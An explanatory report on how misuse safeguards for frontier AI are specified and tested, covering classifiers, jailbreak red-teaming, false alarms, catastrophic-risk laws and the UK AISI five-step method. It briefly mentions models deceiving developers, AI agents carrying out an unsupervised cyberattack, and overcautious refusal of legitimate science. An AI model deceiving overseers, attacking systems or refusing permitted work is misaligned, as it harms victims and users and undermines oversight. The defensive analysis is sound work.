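# How safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI are specified and judged

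## What misuse safeguards are and what a specification of them contains

A misuse safeguard stops people from getting harmful help from an AI model, or detects them trying. Developers need safeguards because a model that can explain a laboratory method or find a flaw in software can do so for someone planning an attack. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

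Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm above a stated, very high level of severity. Laws and companies set that level differently (in California's SB 53, it is defined in deaths and dollars of damage). Most scams and harassment fall below it, however common they are. Companies' frameworks for planning for extreme harm typically cover only a few severe and irreversible risks, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains. The Forum is an industry body of companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

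### Misuse, accident and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways AI can cause harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker asks for help attacking critical infrastructure. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a line that it does not know needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by giving confident answers it knows to be wrong.

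The distinction between accidents, misuse and misalignment matters because the remedies differ. Ordinary testing does a lot to prevent accidents, which involve no adversary, but a human attacker studies the tests and looks for gaps in them. Misuse safeguards therefore have to withstand someone who adapts, and whose skill and patience the designers can only estimate. Safeguards that rely on the model's willingness to refuse are much less useful against misalignment, because the model itself may not be trustworthy. Real incidents can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it.

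### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, for help with growing a dangerous virus.

A developer can first act against misuse before the user types anything. It can block accounts from countries under sanctions, ask for proof of identity, or keep its riskiest functions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, an arrangement called trusted access. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI planned to open the advanced cybersecurity functions of its Astra model to a group of testers first. Account checks deter casual abusers and tie later conduct to a name, but they do not stop a person with a stolen identity, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) points out. They also do not stop a vetted scientist with bad intentions.

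If the account passes, an input classifier checks the request. A classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that flags or blocks dangerous text. The input classifier catches openly dangerous requests before the main model processes them, but it can miss a request whose danger shows only in the answer or across many separate questions.

The request now reaches the main model, which its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains that this training changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge in place. The right input can therefore still draw that knowledge out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise concludes that refusal training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and adds that separate classifiers are now standard on frontier models.

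An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. It can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked harmless. Older versions judged the answer in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which judges the answer together with the conversation around it, but still only one conversation at a time. Testers working for bounties found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to this system, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, but the counts are too low for a precise comparison.

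The steps described so far happen within seconds. Later, the developer can review stored conversations with slower, more expensive models and pass the worst cases to human reviewers. This can reveal patterns, such as one user returning to the same forbidden subject for weeks. By then the user already has the answers, so the review can limit further harm but cannot undo harm already done. It also requires the developer to keep what users write, which many users may not want, and human reviewers are slow.

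When a review confirms abuse, the developer can close the account and, in severe cases, inform the police. It can also retrain its classifiers on the attack that got through. But a banned user may come back under another name, and retraining may not help against a new kind of attack.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan, recorded in the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out much the same sequence of access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair. OpenAI's November 2026 outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, likewise combines model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, the trained refusal is the only layer described here that is sure to come with them. Users can train it away,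 and nobody can recall the copies they have downloaded.

Developers stack the layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Two layers that each miss one dangerous request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a result close to the second case. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap when they deliberately combined different kinds of classifier. A classifier that works from the main model's internal activity shared fewer errors with a text classifier than two text classifiers shared with each other, and the mixed pair performed better than either component alone. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the number of layers until someone has tested them together.

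### What a specification has to name

A developer has to decide whom the layers are meant to stop. A threat model describes who might cause the harm (the threat actor), with what resources, by what route and with what help from the AI model. One might describe a lone biology graduate with a few thousand dollars who wants to grow a known virus and gets stuck when experiments fail. Another might describe a criminal gang with good programmers and plenty of money. Each calls for its own tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends mapping the possible paths to harm so that developers can aim their tests at the abilities that matter.

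Strong safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, so developers tie them to a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger protection is necessary. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to do the damage, and the argument for its safety has to rest on the safeguards. Astra crossed such a threshold when OpenAI rated it Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

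A threshold is meant to capture uplift, the increase in a threat actor's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. If the biology graduate would succeed one time in a hundred without the model and three times in a hundred with it, the uplift is two percentage points. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides almost no uplift. Researchers estimate uplift with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

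A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works for most dangerous questions in a field, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than one that works once. Developers pay or invite people to look for jailbreaks before attackers find them, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made some 198,000 attempts on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no method that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

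That is a strong result, but an intermediate version of the system had also survived the bounty programme without a universal jailbreak, and experts outside the programme then found some with substantial effort. The results of red-teaming therefore depend on who does it. Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the attacker's greater patience.

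With these terms a developer can write a safeguard requirement, which states who the safeguards must stop, from doing what, and under what assumptions. An invented, testable example is that a person with a biology degree and 200 hours to spend cannot use the chat application or the programming interface to get detailed answers to more than a tenth of a fixed list of weapons questions. "Our model will not help with biological weapons" is not a safeguard requirement, because no test could show whether it is true. The UK AI Security Institute has built a five-step evaluation process around safeguard requirements.

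The harm named in the specification determines which subjects the classifiers must learn and which questions the testers ask. The actor determines how hard the testers should try, since a safeguard that stops a novice who spends an afternoon on it may not stop a professional who spends a week. The products matter because people can reach the same model through several of them, each with different protection. A promise about the chat application does not cover a version with weaker restrictions for vetted laboratories.

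Developers find the tolerated failure rate the hardest part to state. They need to specify whether it applies to each request or each determined attacker, because the two rates can be very different. If a safeguard misses 5% of dangerous requests, an attacker who can try 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Even a well-measured rate leaves the overall risk uncertain. Shah and colleagues concede that red-teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers do not yet know how to turn that finding into a figure for overall risk.

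### Rare dangers and false alarms

A specification also has to cover the requests that safeguards should let through, because when dangerous requests are rare, a classifier with a low error rate can still flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 9 or 10 dangerous requests and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 10,500 would be real.

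The problem comes from the base rate, the share of requests that are dangerous, rather than from a flaw in the classifier. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop fewer than 0.5 additional dangerous requests on average. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need over 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban thousands of innocent users for each guilty one.

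Researchers have measured the same effect on a related problem, where the cases to be detected were far less rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to notice when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. One detector ranked cases well, scoring 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it still gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of its alerts were real when all the harmless cases were plainly benign, and about 4% when all of them were easy to confuse with an attack.

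Weapons-related requests are hard to judge when they come from scientists. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems stopped a request for help with a grant application; the proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Legitimate laboratories also write grant applications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* quotes Anthropic as saying of beneficial and harmful biology that "it is often difficult to distinguish between them."

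This is why the strictest safeguards cover narrow subjects. Each additional subject brings its own false alarms. In the invented example, 20 classifiers, each covering one subject and as accurate as the first, could raise up to 2 million false alarms. A developer can rarely justify that many unless a single miss might kill thousands of people.

Better engineering can reduce the number of mistaken refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of real traffic, enough to limit its practical use. Their own system flagged 0.05%, using a first check that needs very little compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier. On 100 million requests, that would cut refusals from 380,000 to 50,000. If dangerous requests are anywhere near as rare as in the example, nearly all of those 50,000 would still be mistakes.

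Over-blocking means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. A model that declined every question about biology would pass any test of its resistance to bioweapons requests but would be useless to doctors. A specification therefore needs to limit wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers, ideally with a separate figure for the scientists most likely to be wrongly refused. Classifier statistics can't settle how many blocked vaccine researchers are acceptable to stop one attacker, because that depends on how bad the harm would be. Anyone assessing a developer's safeguards therefore has to ask first what harm counts, then what exactly the developer promises and what evidence shows that the developer keeps that promise.

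## California's SB 53 and the competing definitions of catastrophe

California was the first US state to define in law which AI harms count as catastrophic. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose another approach. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. The act's main duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which safeguards developers have to describe.

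### What California counts

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

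- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 meets the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model, an exception that roughly follows the idea of uplift. It sets no probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand has to decide for itself whether that is material.

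SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs. If a hacker uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and then steers the break-in, the hacker is supervising the model, so the attack is excluded however much damage it does. The weapons clause covers help given to a person and does not require the model to act unsupervised. Catastrophic misuse therefore comes under SB 53 mainly through weapons. This is strange, because the legislature's findings at the head of the Act list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that justify it.

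A criminal who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone for a week falls between these cases. The criminal intends the harm, but nobody watches the agent cause it. The clause plausibly covers this attack, because an opening instruction is not obviously "meaningful" oversight and courts are meant to read the Act liberally. But the Act does not define "meaningful", and a defendant could argue that choosing the target was enough intervention.

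The definition also applies only to frontier models, which the Act defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with less computing power is outside the Act even if it is just as dangerous, and the legislature conceded in its findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

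### New York's copy and Europe's list

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra, a legal news service. McKay, in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, reported a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state enacted that version in December 2025. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 27 March 2026.

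The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 people, the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and the condition that no human supervises a cyberattack. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, notes that the computing and revenue thresholds also match California's. New York lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50 in the same amendment that dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

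The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty figure. The definition covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", as quoted by Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy. The risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

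The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet those duties. Developers that sign it have to consider a fixed list of four risks in an appendix, and then look for others that their own model might create. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The cyber entry covers models that make attacks easier for malicious people, which SB 53 leaves out.

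### The companies' own lines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, sets a much higher threshold. Under its definition, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. At a minimum, that is 2,000 people or $200 billion, about 40 times and 200 times California's figures. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and "economic damage" is broader than damage to property. OpenAI uses the definition to choose which abilities to track. The framework's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do rather than how many people would die.

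Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets its thresholds by what a model can do, and calls them Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The first cyber level uses the same phrase. The framework doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, so a reader cannot tell whether 60 deaths would qualify. Because the harm is "expected", the definition also takes probability into account, so a small chance of a very deadly attack can weigh as much as a large chance of a less deadly one.

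Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. Its first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Using the plain meaning spares the company from arguing about whether an attack would kill 900 people or 1,100, which nobody can forecast, but it also gives outsiders a less precise standard to hold the company to. Anthropic's more exact commitments are in its thresholds for particular abilities, such as CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons.

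A developer covered by SB 53 has to address the risks in the statute, even if its voluntary policy sets the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths.

### Three scenarios

Suppose a frontier model materially contributes to three crimes. In the first, it gives a small group expert-level help that they could not have found elsewhere, and their chemical attack kills 60 people. In the second, a criminal gang directs the model in a cyberattack that costs its victims $2 billion. In the third, fraudsters use the model to take $3 billion from many victims in separate incidents, each involving far less than $1 billion.

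| Definition | Chemical attack, 60 deaths | Directed cyberattack, $2 billion | Fraud, $3 billion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| EU Code of Practice | Counts, as a named risk | Counts if large-scale and sophisticated | Not named as such; the developer has to consider it |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Below the line | Below the line | Below the line |
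| Google DeepMind, "severe scale" | No figure; weapons are a listed subject | No figure; cyberattack is a listed subject | No figure; fraud is not a listed subject |
| Anthropic, plain meaning | Probably counts | Arguable | Doubtful |

The chemical attack meets every criterion in the two state laws, though its deaths alone would not have reached New York's original threshold of 100. It falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI would not necessarily ignore a model able to help with such an attack. OpenAI judges the model's ability, and an ability that one group uses to kill 60 people might let another kill thousands.

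The cyberattack does not meet the California and New York definitions because a human directed it. Its $2 billion cost is twice the required damage, but it might not all count even if the model had run the attack unsupervised. The statutes count only damage to, or loss of, property, and much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost business. They define property as "tangible or intangible", which may or may not include a week of missed sales. The EU Code avoids both difficulties by referring to the scale and sophistication of the attack instead.

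The fraud does the most financial damage of the three and fits the definitions worst. The states' list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, but only where nobody supervises the model. Each victim's loss is also a separate incident, though prosecutors could try to argue that a coordinated campaign is a single one, since neither statute defines "incident". OpenAI's definition allows adding up losses, but $3 billion is only about 1.5% of its threshold, even on the lowest reading. The EU definition fits somewhat better, because fraud against thousands of people is a harm that spreads at scale. A developer could also treat mass deception as harmful manipulation, but it could equally conclude that fraud is not a systemic risk because it needs no frontier abilities.

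### What developers have to write and report

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it reviews those safeguards before release, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this in the system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a release.

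Some of the information is not public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may also redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but the Act does not require it to send that text to the state.

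Developers' duty to report a "critical safety incident" mostly applies only after actual harm. Under the text in AGORA, the term covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The one clause that doesn't require harm concerns models that deceive their developers. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone does not qualify. A developer could find that its weapons classifiers had been off for a month and, if no disaster followed, have no duty under this provision to tell the state.

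New York's law covers the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services can write regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. New York also requires faster reporting, within 72 hours of when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened.

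In Europe, a developer that signs the Code writes a framework stating which levels of risk it accepts, what safeguards each level requires, and when it expects its models to exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the remaining commitments, including a detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office before a model goes on the market. The developer sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it, but publishes only summaries, and only "as necessary". Compared with SB 53, the Code therefore gives the regulator more of a developer's plans and the public less.

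The Code and SB 53 overlap enough for one document to serve for both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
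| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for filing failures | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
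| Position in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### Who decides what is adequate

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of protection for safeguards. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the developer decides what adequate means. A company that published a weak framework and followed it would comply. A developer must also explain how it uses outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require it to hire any.

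The Act makes a company's promises enforceable. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about it, which was hard to do while these policies were purely voluntary. But the developer can change its framework without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Act also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because the Attorney General can check whether a company has met a testable safeguard requirement but has little to check if the company promised only "appropriate mitigations".

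Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. One required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. A later analysis for the California Legislature records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. New York's law also became less strict. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text has neither the outside audits nor the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. California kept protections for employees who work on these risks, but not for contractors.

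In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can disagree with them. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and it expects developers to keep up with the state of the art. It also requires independent outside evaluation. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions, one for a model "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and one for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and have a model taken off the market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out these powers article by article.

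It is less certain whether the AI Office can use them well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

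California's first big lawsuit over dangerous AI abilities shows that SB 53 may play little part in such cases. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's own agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 prohibits. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No human attacker directed the agents, so the event is closer to what SB 53's cyber clause describes than most misuse is. But such an attack meets the law's definition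 of catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses are a foreseeable result.

Congress may replace the state laws with a stricter federal law, or override them without a comparable replacement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that one safety group criticised as too weak. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, but would give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care would let someone other than the developer decide whether safeguards were good enough. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

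### Low lines and high lines

Past attacks are the best argument for a low threshold. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, most of them mildly. That attack would probably exceed California's threshold once the serious injuries are counted, but it would fall well below OpenAI's. The 2017 NotPetya malware outbreak, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a widely cited estimate. That is a twentieth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". A policy that starts at OpenAI's figures covers events with almost no precedent in terrorism or cybercrime, and could exclude attacks as bad as the worst that people remember.

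A low threshold also fits what developers can test. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon. They are much less able to predict whether the weapon would kill 60 people or 6,000, because that depends on the weather, the crowd and the attacker's competence. If both cases need the same safeguards, a high threshold adds an estimate that nobody can make reliably.

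The case for a high threshold is that moderately severe harms are far more varied than extreme ones, so a low threshold covers more subjects and causes more false alarms for researchers and security professionals. The EU Code acknowledges this problem and encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Police, courts and insurers already deal, if imperfectly, with large thefts and single attacks, but no institution can repair the damage from a pandemic that kills millions. A company with limited staff therefore has good reason to assign its best people to preventing such a pandemic.

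How low the threshold should be depends largely on what happens when a risk crosses it. In California, the company publishes a document and sends a summary to a state office, so a low threshold places little burden on a large company and gives the public earlier warning. If the company had to withhold the model from everyone, a threshold of 50 casualties could block a great deal of useful work to prevent a harm that might be unlikely. OpenAI's high threshold is easier to defend for decisions about withholding a model, provided the company also has rules for less severe harms.

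Changing the thresholds would not close the largest gap in the two state laws. Even if California lowered its damage threshold from $1 billion to $1 million, its definition would still exclude an attack in which a ransomware gang used a frontier model to shut down a city's hospitals, as long as a gang member supervised the model.

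## The UK AI Security Institute's five steps for specifying and testing safeguards

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their safeguards but does not prescribe a way to test them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had already proposed a method on 4 February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out the method, and a short Template turns it into questions that developers can answer about their own safeguards.

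The Institute wanted developers to test safeguards and report the results in a standard way. Developers still vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so outsiders often cannot compare one company's protection with another's.

### Five steps and three classes of safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post summarising the method, divides the work into five steps:

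1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List and describe the safeguards planned for the released system.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work, with outsiders either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

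The order of the steps is important because a developer that writes its requirements after seeing the test results can limit them to what its safeguards already stop.

For the second step, the Institute sorts safeguards into three classes. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behavior out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep threat actors away from the system altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two classes working over time. Without them, even a developer with several layers of classifiers would have no planned way to keep up with new attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer with safeguards of all three kinds. To maintain its safeguards, the developer pays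 for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its models on them every 24 hours.

The Principles do not cover safeguards against theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), so a developer could complete all five steps carefully and still leave the weights poorly guarded. This is a large exclusion because a thief, like someone who downloads a published model, escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Shah and colleagues treat security against theft as a separate set of measures for this reason.

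### From a usage rule to a requirement

Many companies' terms of use contain a rule like "users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks". The rule governs users' behaviour, so a tester cannot check whether the developer has met it. The AI Security Institute suggests rewording such a rule as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. This makes the developer responsible, but the requirement is still too vague to test. The example below develops it further, using invented figures.

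"Malicious cyberattacks" covers everything from a crude scam email to an attack on a city's water supply, so the developer has to choose which attacks its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic, for example, has published a list of the cyber harms that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are and are not designed to prevent. Testers can't attack a real water plant, so the developer also needs a stand-in, such as a set of tasks on a simulated plant that the threat actor could not complete without the model's help.

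"Users" is just as broad, since it covers both teenagers and foreign intelligence agencies. Clymer and colleagues plan for a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer worried about attacks on water plants might plan for someone who can program but has never attacked industrial equipment.

The requirement then needs a limit on time and money, because every safeguard so far seems to fail given enough effort. The Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested for a report in December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). If the requirement allowed attackers unlimited effort, all of those systems would fail it, including any that took an expert weeks to break. A limit lets testers distinguish a safeguard that takes an afternoon to break from one that takes a month.

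Developers must also name the products, since each may be protected differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report on each major version they offer rather than once per model.

Finally, the developer writes down its assumptions and what would count as failure. The assumption about whether an attacker can use jailbreaks that other people have found deserves particular care, because most novices could not invent a jailbreak but could copy one from a website.

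| | Weak version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Malicious cyberattacks | Using the model to complete any of 40 set tasks, each a step in an attack on a simulated water plant |
| Actor | Users | One person who can program but has no experience of attacking industrial systems |
| Resources | Not stated | 100 hours and $10,000 |
| Products | Not stated | Chat application, coding tool and programming interface |
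| Assumptions | Not stated | The person has no vetted account and no stolen copy of the model, but can use any jailbreak published online |
| Failure condition | Not stated | With this budget, any one of 20 testers, each at least as skilled as this person, completes more than 4 of the 40 tasks through any of the products |

The test now gives a yes-or-no result. The finished requirement is also clearly narrow, since it doesn't cover a gang of ten, a corrupt employee at a vetted security firm or an attack on a hospital. Each of those would need its own requirement. The developer should also add a limit on over-blocking, perhaps that the safeguards wrongly refuse no more than 1% of a set of ordinary security tasks.

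### What each kind of evidence can establish

Red-teaming is the only common test in which skilled people study the safeguards and change their approach when something fails, as a real attacker would. It can establish roughly how much time and skill a successful attack takes, but it is much worse at showing that attacks rarely succeed. If all 20 testers in the example failed, the true success rate among people like them could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To get that figure below 1%, about 300 testers would all have to fail. Developers can't easily recruit 300 experts, but they can make up for having fewer by choosing testers who are clearly better than the attackers they fear.

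Red-teaming misleads when the testers are weaker than real attackers, which can happen even if they are brilliant. Clymer and colleagues, who draw on the Principles here, name several causes:

- Testers who own shares in the developer may not want to find a flaw that delays a release.
- Bored testers stop looking for new attacks. The paper's imaginary developer pays its contractors a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the others.
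- Testers may have less information than attackers will. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at release, testers need to see it beforehand.

Testers may also attack a different system from the one the public gets. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic said that its large red-teaming exercises used earlier classifiers than the ones it later deployed, which were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms. It conceded that the deployed system might be less robust than those exercises implied.

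Fixed test sets are lists of questions that a developer runs through its safeguards automatically. They cost little to run and are repeatable, so they suit comparisons between versions, and they are the natural way to measure over-blocking. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase that red-teamers looking only for jailbreaks would have missed.

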